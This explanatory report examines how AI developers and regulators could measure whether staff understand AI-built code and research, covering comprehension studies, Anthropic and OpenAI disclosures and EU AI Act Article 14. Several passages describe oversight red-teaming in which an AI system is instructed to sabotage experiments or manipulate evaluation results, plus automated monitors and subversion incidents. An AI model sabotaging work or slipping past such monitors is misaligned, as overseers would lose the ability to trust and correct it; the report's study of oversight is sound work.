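# Measuring human understanding as an indicator for AI developers and regulators

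## What it would mean to measure human understanding of AI-built systems

AI developers now use AI to write much of their code and do part of their research, including research for the next AI system. People still give the instructions, review the results and are responsible for what happens. Software engineering researchers have begun to ask how well those people understand what they approve, and often call the shortfall cognitive debt or comprehension debt. Both terms extend "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team whose project stalled in its eighth week. The students blamed messy code. But when Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together.

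A comprehension metric is a number or grade for how well particular people understand a particular system or change. If a regulator or a company's own board asks an AI developer whether its staff still understand the systems that AI helps to build, a checkable answer, unlike a plain "yes", would name the people, what they are supposed to understand, and the task they performed to show it. For example, the company might report that last month it drew 50 changes at random and planted an error in each, and that the assigned reviewers found 36 of the errors. An inspector could then ask for the list of changes and repeat the draw to see whether the result holds up.

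A hypothetical developer merges 5,000 AI-made changes into its shared codebase each week, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. An AI-made change is an alteration to code, data, training or experiments that an AI system mainly wrote. If a reviewer spends fifteen minutes on each change, review takes 1,250 hours a week, or the full working time of about 31 people. At two minutes per change, it takes about four people. In either case, the company could truthfully report that a human had reviewed every change.

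### Whose understanding, and of what

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) treats comprehension as success in working out what code means, judged against the developer's task. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. Under both definitions, a score means little unless evaluators specify what the understanding is for.

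How much a person needs to understand depends on their role. The engineer who prompted an AI to make a change is its author, and should know why the change exists and how it works. A reviewer, who neither wrote nor prompted for the change, has to judge it without prior familiarity. The manager who decides whether a training run goes ahead can leave most of the code to others but must know who understands which part. An outside inspector needs to know enough to tell good evidence from bad.

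A measure of understanding also depends on what is to be understood. This might be one change, one component such as the code that loads training data, or a whole training run, including its data, objectives and settings and the reasons for them. The finished model's behaviour is even harder to understand, because training produces it and no engineer writes it line by line. Someone could explain every line of the training code and still fail to predict how the model will respond to a request.

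Storey points out that software development has never required anyone to understand everything, and depends instead on enough understanding across a team. Averages can mislead here because they don't show how that understanding is distributed. In a team of ten engineers with ten components, each engineer might be able to explain a different component, or all ten might be able to explain only the same one. The average engineer understands a tenth of the system in both cases, but in the second case nobody can explain the other nine components. It makes more sense to count the people who can explain each component. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources, and one proposal they collected takes roughly this approach. Once a quarter, a team would pick the files that change most often, check which of them came from AI, and test whether two engineers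 can explain each one.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is self-report, in which people rate their own understanding. Oertel and colleagues had 35 people (students, academic staff and professional developers) write one short program unaided and another with an AI chat tool, then rate their understanding of each from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for both. Of the 33 people with usable ratings, 18 gave both programs the same rating.

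The ratings were still informative, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time to find a planted error. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that students who claimed to understand their code better also scored better when tested on it. So self-report deserves more credit than it usually gets, at least among volunteers, who have nothing to lose from a low rating, unlike an engineer whose manager reads the answers. A decline would also be hard to see on a scale where most people choose the top rating.

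A proxy measure is a quantity that people record because they believe it tracks understanding. The obvious example is time spent on review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would log how AI researchers divide their hours, including time spent reviewing AI output. The paper offers review time as a measure of how much oversight takes place, and warns that time is an imperfect guide to quality.

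*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. In the study, ten experienced developers used a coding agent, an AI tool that edits files and runs commands by itself, on an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. Four developers passed most of the automated tests and explained their work well. They had source code open for 1.5% of the session. Four others did worse on both counts and had it open for 7.7%, though one person accounts for most of that. Ranking the two groups by reading time would have put the weaker group first.

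Working code is no more reliable as a proxy for understanding. One of the ten developers had code that passed 112 of 136 tests, but scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the work and admitted to not having really looked at any files. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for explanation. The comparison is rough because the explanation scores cover the first two tasks, while the test counts cover all six. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), an earlier experiment with GitHub Copilot, the participant with the best task result passed 13 of 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

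Demonstrated understanding is understanding that a person shows by performing a task. Oertel and colleagues timed participants as they searched for seeded defects, errors that a tester places on purpose to see whether a reviewer finds them. They put four defects, such as a flipped condition or a number shifted by one, in each program the participant had produced and five in a program the participant had never seen.

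| Code under test | Seeded defects found | Average time per defect | Median self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 5 |
| Written with AI chat | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 5 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | not asked |

People who had prompted for code knew it much better than strangers did, but somewhat less well than people who had written code unaided knew theirs. The second difference was barely statistically significant. The programs were tiny, with one method each, and the chat model was a modest one run on the researchers' own hardware. The bottom row may matter most for the invented developer, because its reviewers mostly see changes that they neither wrote nor prompted for.

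A tester can also ask for an explanation. Qiao and colleagues graded explanations of the finished solution from 0 to 4. An answer that did not explain how the solution worked scored 0, one that got a central mechanism wrong scored 1, and one that made an important error or covered only minor parts scored 2. A correct but narrow account of the central mechanism scored 3, and a 4 required covering several mechanisms and a substantial part of the change. The graders compared each answer with the code the developer had submitted, so a fluent account of how such features usually work was not enough.

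The last kind of evidence is attestation, a signed statement by a responsible person that something is true. At the invented developer, the head of training might sign a statement before each large run that named engineers have read, and can explain, every change to the training code since the last one. Having to sign gives the head of training a strong reason to check, but the signature itself adds no knowledge of the code. The attestation's value depends on what the signer looked at first, and one based on a staff survey is still self-report.

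### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated with another grader or on another day. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, counting the words in an engineer's explanation gives the same result every time, but the count is almost useless as a measure of understanding.

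Seeded defects are easy to grade, but four of them make a coarse test of one person, because each miss lowers the score by 25 points. The average over 35 people is more reliable than any individual score. Explanations are harder to grade because graders can disagree about them. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the three graders' agreement on the solution explanations was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had already refined the rubric on the same answers, so agreement on a fresh set might be lower. The graders were also AI models, which can agree with each other while making the same mistake, and this is a drawback in a test of whether people can oversee AI.

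Validity is harder to establish, and the field has no standard for it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a mapping study of 95 papers, found only 37 that measured comprehension in a single way. The rest combined measures, most often correctness and time. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) tried to find out which measures are valid, though its title uses the word "reliability". Five senior engineers ranked eight pieces of code by difficulty over several anonymous rounds, revising their views as they saw the group's. The researchers then took 14 common measures from 44 students working on the same code and compared each with the experts' ranking. The time students needed to answer questions about the code's output matched the ranking best. Subjective ratings and free-text summaries matched it weakly, and questions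 about the code's form, such as how many loops it has, barely matched it or correlated negatively with it. The result is useful to anyone writing a test, but the experts ranked how hard the code was, not how well a particular engineer understood it.

Whether a test finds a loss of understanding can depend on the type of question it uses. Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Afterwards the students had to pick which of two equivalent pieces of code was their own. The chatbot group got 96% right and the agent group 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The agent group also did clearly worse on questions about what a snippet was for. But when asked what would happen to the game if a line changed, the groups scored 75% and 74%. A company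 that used only questions of this last type could honestly report no loss of understanding. For some purposes it might be right, because predicting the effect of a change looks closer to an overseer's job than recognising one's own code. The researchers leave open whether those questions were too easy or whether agent users understood the game's behaviour but not its code.

Memory also affects the results of the seeded-defect test. Oertel and colleagues' participants said that they found 59% of the defects they caught in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. That advantage should fade within weeks, so an engineer called to an incident six months later will have to rely on something else. None of these experiments asked anyone to explain a training run or predict a model's behaviour, so we can only guess whether their methods would work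 for those tasks.

### Process and outcome indicators

Companies already collect many process and outcome indicators, but these don't measure understanding directly. Process indicators, such as the share of AI-made changes that a named person approved, measure whether a procedure took place. Outcome indicators, such as the number of defects that escaped review, measure results.

Tavantzis and colleagues found practitioners writing about "comprehension gates", which require a developer to explain an AI-made change before merging it. In one version, the coding agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. The quiz answers are demonstrated understanding, but the share of changes that went through the gate is a process indicator, which a company can bring to 100% with a quiz that everyone passes.

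Outcome indicators are harder to fake, and they are what most people ultimately care about. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the proportion of AI-generated outputs found to have defects, how serious the defects are, and how late they are discovered. Practitioners track how long a team takes to recover from a failure and how often a change causes one. But these figures change for many reasons. If the AI system writes better code, defects fall whether or not anybody understands the code.

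Something like this happened in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. After the test, all the students had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did about as well as the others. The statistical analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out, because the agent had left these students with better code to build on but a weaker understanding of it. A manager who looked only at the finished extensions would have seen nothing wrong. A twenty-minute task cannot show how long such a balance lasts once the code grows and the easy extensions run out.

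### Three uses of a number

How robust a comprehension metric must be depends on who acts on it. For internal management, it can be crude. If the invented developer's reviewers found 80% of seeded defects in March and 65% in June, a manager has reason to investigate, even if neither figure is exact and no other company measures the same way. The manager also knows what else changed that spring, which helps in interpreting the drop.

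Reporting to outsiders, such as a board or regulator, also requires a definition that stays fixed from one quarter to the next and a way to check the figure. Chan and colleagues note that "human review" can mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. They suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting on the automation of AI research, perhaps as industry-wide totals, because some of the figures would expose a company's strategy or weak spots. Their paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, but none of its fourteen metrics tests what staff understand. The nearest are surveys, time logs, defect counts and an experiment on whether a company's oversight systems would catch an AI system told to sabotage its work. A regulator that adopted all fourteen would learn a good deal about automation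 but would still have to infer how much people understand.

The most demanding use is as a threshold, a value at which some action becomes due. The invented developer might commit itself to stop merging AI-made changes into its training code whenever reviewers find fewer than 70% of seeded defects. The exact value and its margin of error would then matter, because an unlucky sample could halt the work. Staff would also have a reason to raise the score without improving their understanding, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Someone would also have to justify the choice of 70%. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, the average person who had prompted for the code would have met that threshold and the average newcomer to it would have missed it, but the programs were only a single method long. The right figure for training code depends on what an undetected error there could do, which experiments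 on short Java programs cannot establish.

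## What AI developers report today about automated research

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how they monitor it. They publish far less on whether their staff understand the results, and most of that comes from surveys and interviews. Chan and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for what developers could report, so it is a good standard for judging what developers publish now.

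### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the amount of oversight that AI research needs minus the amount it gets. If careful review of the invented developer's 5,000 weekly changes takes 1,250 hours and its reviewers spend 500, the gap is 750 hours. It would shrink if reviewers worked longer, or if the AI system made fewer errors and its changes needed less checking.

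The paper distinguishes oversight from the capacity for it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have this capacity but leave it unused because review costs money or people are careless.

The paper gives no unit for oversight, so the hours above are only an illustration. It also does not say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for it. Instead, it tracks changes in how much oversight is needed. A company that followed the proposal could learn that its oversight gap was widening, but not how large the gap was.

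Automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on review. But agents produce more work per day than people do, and their errors may be harder to notice. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of the codebase that they need to spot errors.

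### Fourteen metrics

The proposed metrics fall into four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from records of daily work, and organisational metrics from budgets, staffing and policies. The last column shows which part of the oversight gap Chan and colleagues expect each metric to inform. Metrics marked with a dash concern only the extent of automation or the pace of AI progress.

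| No. | Metric | Group | Part of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI performance on research tasks | Experimental | – |
| 2 | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Experimental | Need |
| 3 | Red-teaming of oversight | Experimental | Capacity |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Experimental | Need |
| 5 | Gains in computing efficiency | Experimental | – |
| 6 | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Survey | Capacity |
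| 7 | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey | Achieved, need |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Operational | Achieved |
| 9 | Defects in AI output, by level of review | Operational | Achieved, need |
| 10 | Incidents of AI subversion | Operational | Need |
| 11 | Headcount and spread of performance | Organisational | Capacity, achieved |
| 12 | Distribution of computing power | Organisational | – |
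| 13 | Computing as a share of research spending | Organisational | – |
| 14 | Lists of what AI systems may do unreviewed | Organisational | Need |

Understanding belongs under capacity, where the paper puts expertise. Only three metrics inform capacity, and all three could improve while staff understood less.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to test them. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate evaluation results in a sealed-off copy of its research environment, then reports the percentage of attempts that its oversight catches. It can calculate this percentage because, as in a seeded-defect test, it knows the total number of attempts. But the score measures the whole oversight system, including automated monitors. If monitors caught 95 of 100 attempts and human reviewers caught none, the company would report 95%. Reporting the human catches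 separately would bring this metric much closer to a test of understanding.

The staff survey asks researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task, including the review of AI output. A reviewer who says AI has halved review time may have better tools or may be reading less closely. Headcount is an even cruder guide, since the same hundred researchers might be supervising five times as much work as last year. For individual performance, Chan and colleagues suggest proxies such as salary, computing budget or the number of code commits, which are saved changes to the codebase. An engineer can raise their commit count by committing more AI-written code without reading any of it.

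Time logs and defect records measure oversight achieved. The logs would not capture how hard researchers concentrate or the thinking they do away from the screen. Chan and colleagues expect more from the defect records, which they say track the oversight gap directly. A company would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, data analyses and training-run monitoring logs, and record each item's defects and who or what had reviewed it. If closely reviewed work had as many late defects as barely reviewed work, the company would have reason to doubt its reviewers, unless they had reviewed the riskiest changes most closely.

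Defect records include only the defects that someone has found. If staff understood the code less and noticed fewer defects, the recorded rate could fall, and the company would seem to be doing better. Seeded defects avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are.

Two other metrics come close to measuring understanding. Metric 2 compares AI systems working alone with teams of people and AI. If the people mostly check the AI's work and the mixed teams do better, human oversight is still improving the results. Metric 7 would add a short survey to the approval of large training runs and other major decisions, including a question about how people oversaw any AI involved. A company could also ask the approver to explain the run at that point.

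With only modest changes, a few of the fourteen metrics could therefore test directly what a person understands, but a company following the paper's advice would probably reach those late. For tracking oversight, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the decision survey, time logs and permission lists, which are the most feasible. They rate defect records as the most work, and their table of recommendations omits red-teaming of oversight.

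### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production. A regulator comparing two companies would first have to decide which code to count.

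The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But quantity still matters for oversight. If the amount of code to review grew at the same rate, an engineer who spent an hour a day reading code in 2024 would now need eight hours at the same pace.

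In a passage about the future of work, Anthropic says that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude. Further on, it says that human code review has already become one. It gives no figures for how long changes wait or how much time reviewers spend on each one. A bottleneck is reassuring in one respect, because work piles up only if the company makes it wait for review, but it also creates pressure to bypass reviewers.

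Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, a Claude system that checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The company's analysis found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a substantial gain in safety that does not require anyone to understand the changes.

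The document comes closest to addressing human understanding when it defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Its evidence for the second criterion is staff opinion. Anthropic says its employees don't fully agree, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. Even a rigorous measurement would show only how readable the code is, not whether anyone has read it.

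Staff also correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. Anthropic treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, which is plausible, but the same decline would appear if staff checked less carefully. The company's success rate does not show which explanation is right, because another Claude model does the grading and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. One unnamed employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." No figure in the document would show whether this experience is typical.

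In September, Anthropic reported how much AI contributes to its research as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rated its work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 4 accounted for 26% of the work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

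Anthropic's post notes that the company's own models made the ratings, which draw on internal records such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The scale is also limited as a guide to oversight, because Level 4 assumes a supervisor but the rating is the same whether that person could explain every step or only glanced at the result. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the index is evidence about how much oversight the research needs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic itself said AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder for humans to understand or control.

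The post also reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviews agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, for more automated review. About 50 cases a week go to people. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see at most about one in a million through this route.

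That ratio may be sensible if the automated systems choose well, but it makes people's knowledge of what the agents do depend heavily on that choice. The count of 50 does not measure how well the readers understand what they see. Raj also reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics, which would at least put the counts under outside scrutiny.

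### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures automation by how long agents run. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

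None of these figures can be converted into Anthropic's. Agents that run for three times as long as people work might be leading a quarter of the research, or much more or less, depending on what they do in that time. OpenAI cautions that the easiest indicators to gather, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret.

Its most relevant figure for oversight is the share of successful tasks in which a human intervened. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks of different lengths. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This is better evidence of active human control than a count of approvals, because somebody had to step in during the work. It is still weak evidence of understanding, because the researcher might have caught a flaw in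 an experiment's design or only supplied a missing file name.

Changes in the figure will also be hard to interpret. If interventions become rarer, the agents may have improved or the researchers may have stopped following the work closely. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know how many interventions the work required, a problem that defect records share.

OpenAI also reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting sessions, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at fixing infrastructure problems. That is probably right, but people also learned about the infrastructure from each other in those conversations. The document includes no measure of how much of that knowledge staff still have.

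### What staff say about their own understanding

The most detailed evidence from inside a developer is an older study of how AI is changing work at Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and many described checking what Claude produced, especially when the stakes were high.

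The study shows AI both helping and harming comprehension. Among respondents, 42% used Claude daily to help them understand existing code. But some people spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, partly because they had to understand code they had not written. Others missed what they used to learn by accident. Engineers who look for a bug by hand read a lot of code unrelated to it and learn how the system works along the way. They lose that chance when Claude goes straight to the bug.

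Using Claude well requires supervision, which requires coding skills that may fade when people rely on Claude too much. Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers occasionally do a task by hand to stay sharp. Others were unconcerned. One said that the skills could come back if needed, and another thought that faster experimentation had sped up their learning. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was. These are fair answers to a worry about writing code, but they are less convincing about supervision, because an engineer needs the skill when the AI makes a mistake and may not know that it has made one.

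The transcripts show that people intervened less between February and August 2025. The longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. However, the study relies on staff's own accounts of what they understood. Anthropic asked respondents for their names at the start of the study's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, and acknowledges that employees may have inflated their praise of Claude as a result.

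In a May 2026 review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a different staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed staff who used Claude Opus 4.6, and argued in the report that this model and its less capable ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

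METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make but keeps the objection about calibration. It also notes that neither the risk report nor the review covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

These criticisms apply at least as strongly to self-reported understanding. Suppose the invented developer asks ten team leads whether they could explain the training code they approved last month. Nine say yes and one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a yes gives a perfect score, although the person who left it may be unable to explain the code. A larger sample, finer answer options and a separate count of blanks would all help and take little effort. But people can still sincerely misjudge what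 they know, so the company would also have to test some of the respondents, perhaps through random checks of engineers on recent changes, and compare the results with their answers.

In a more recent poll, in March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees across its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic said it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, but it had no way to tell how much lower. The size of the error in an average self-rating of understanding would also be unknown.

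### Why disclosure is patchy

In January 2026, before most of these figures appeared, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reported the findings of a workshop with researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It found that outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. According to the report, these releases were patchy because companies often have little incentive to spend money on collecting the information, what they do collect may be commercially sensitive, and they may share selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors.

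Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more, and Anthropic says it will keep publishing its measurements. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that companies publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. The complaint about the extent of automation is therefore weaker than it was. But the same three reasons suggest that understanding will be among the last things companies disclose. Testing engineers takes them away from other work, the results would show which parts of the system nobody at the company can explain, and a low score would not impress investors.

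The likely direction of bias also differs. A company might exaggerate how much of its research AI does in order to look advanced or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, understate it for fear of government intervention, so an outsider cannot be sure which way to correct the figure. With a comprehension metric, nearly every incentive favours reporting a high score, so an outsider would at least know to suspect that the score is too high.

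CSET's list of indicators also lacks a measure of human understanding. It includes how often people review AI work or intervene in it, what researchers say about their experience, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Yet Toner and colleagues say that researchers already find it challenging to understand fully what today's AI systems produce. The workshop's purpose was to find signs of how quickly automation was advancing, and understanding came up mainly as something that automation might erode.

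Participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers a larger say. They describe several options, including a two-tier system with detailed figures for government and general ones for the public. A comprehension metric would suit the confidential tier, at least at first. A company is more likely to admit that only one engineer can explain its data-loading code if its competitors won't read about it. An agency that received the underlying test results could also check whether the score was credible.

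## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and how compliance could be tested

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which figures to publish about human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to understand what the systems can and cannot do. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The article doesn't require companies to publish a score, and it specifies no test or pass mark, so regulators and companies still have to work out what would count as proof of compliance.

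Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants. The software company is the provider because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system professionally, and the recruiters who check the rankings are the overseers. Article 14 fits products like this one. Whether it also applies to an AI developer's own research is a separate question.

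### What overseers must be able to do

Under the current text of Article 14(4), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things.

| Point | What the overseer is enabled to do | Example at the supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the software often misreads foreign qualifications, and notice when rankings look odd |
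| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Notice that they have stopped reading low-ranked applications |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability, a percentile or neither |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview somebody the software ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

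An inspector can check points (d) and (e) quickly by asking a recruiter to overturn a ranking and then stop the software. Points (a) and (c) concern understanding, which is harder to observe, and (b) concerns recruiters' awareness of their own tendency to rely too much on the software's output.

The words "are enabled" can be read in two ways. Under the weaker reading, the provider only has to supply a clear manual and a warning about over-reliance, whether or not anybody learns from them. Under the stronger reading, the overseers must actually understand the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject the weaker reading in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the provider's measures work. Their argument concerns point (b), but it applies equally to (a) and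 (c).

However, even the effectiveness requirement is about what is possible, because the system must be one that people "can" effectively oversee. A provider also can't control whether a recruiter at another company reads the manual or gets enough sleep. The most plausible reading is therefore an intermediate one, in which the provider must make understanding achievable in practice for the kind of people who will do the job. A provider can test this by giving the software and its instructions to, for example, 30 trained recruiters. If only five can explain what a score means, the provider has not enabled them to understand the system. If 28 can, the deployer is mainly responsible for the other two.

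Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This demands more than enabling those people to understand the system. A chain whose recruiters do not understand the software cannot defend itself by showing that it offered them a course. But the article does not define "necessary", and paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

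According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who can overrule whom, so it is reasonable evidence of authority but no evidence of competence.

### Dates, penalties and guidance

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of either article. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

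If the software company puts its ranking tool on the market before December 2027, the new duties will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to regulated products where another EU law gives equivalent protection.

The AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, when providers breach their duties under Article 16 or deployers breach theirs under Article 26. A chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Article 14 is not listed among the provisions that carry these fines, but Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a breach of it counts as a breach of Article 16, which obliges providers to meet the requirements for high-risk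 systems.

If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, will usually enforce the Act. It can demand information, carry out inspections and seek fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that gave it an inflated comprehension score would therefore risk a fine.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which used to require all providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not, to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any individual a specific level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm alert, calls this an "obligation of means", as opposed to a purely voluntary one. Companies must make an effort but don't have to achieve a result. Article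 26(2) has no such disclaimer. This supports reading it as a demand for actual competence, but only weakly, because the legislators did not reopen Article 26 and may never have considered the contrast.

Companies often show that they comply with EU product rules by following harmonised standards, technical documents whose followers are presumed to comply with the law. A draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development in December 2025. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the rules. The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. The drafts described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* instead cover which systems count as high-risk and what companies must tell the public.

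Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a more detailed, non-binding guide to Article 14. Two of its recommendations are close to a comprehension metric. To counter over-reliance, the guide recommends building a "forced error mode" into the system, which is a seeded-defect test of its intended users' judgement and how far they trust the system. It also recommends that companies evaluate staff after training them on high-risk systems, to make sure they have absorbed the training.

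The forced error mode would help the two companies divide the work. The provider knows how its software fails, so it can build realistic errors, and the deployer can then test its own recruiters with them. Somebody must make sure that a planted error never takes effect. That is easy with a job application but takes more care with an insulin pump, one of the guide's two running examples.

### Checklists and empirical tests

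Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between the extremes of auditing by checklist and observing overseers at work. Their sample checklist items include whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the observational approach, researchers watch overseers for a set period and record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

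Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an auditor could tick every box even if the overseers miss most errors. Langer and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a complete checklist, because each requirement can be broken down indefinitely. An item on training could lead to others on what the training covered, how long a recruiter may work without a break, and what skills the chain should look for when it appoints overseers. It is also unclear how often the auditor should return and whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new audit.

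Empirical tests directly measure how well people oversee an AI system, and regulators already expect something similar from makers of medical devices. But the tests require people who can design and interpret experiments, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. If recruiters at the supermarket chain do well, that doesn't show that a bank's loan officers would, even if both use software from the same provider. A company would also have to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. A single study may not be enough either, and Langer and colleagues suggest that some requirements may have to rest on reviews that combine many studies.

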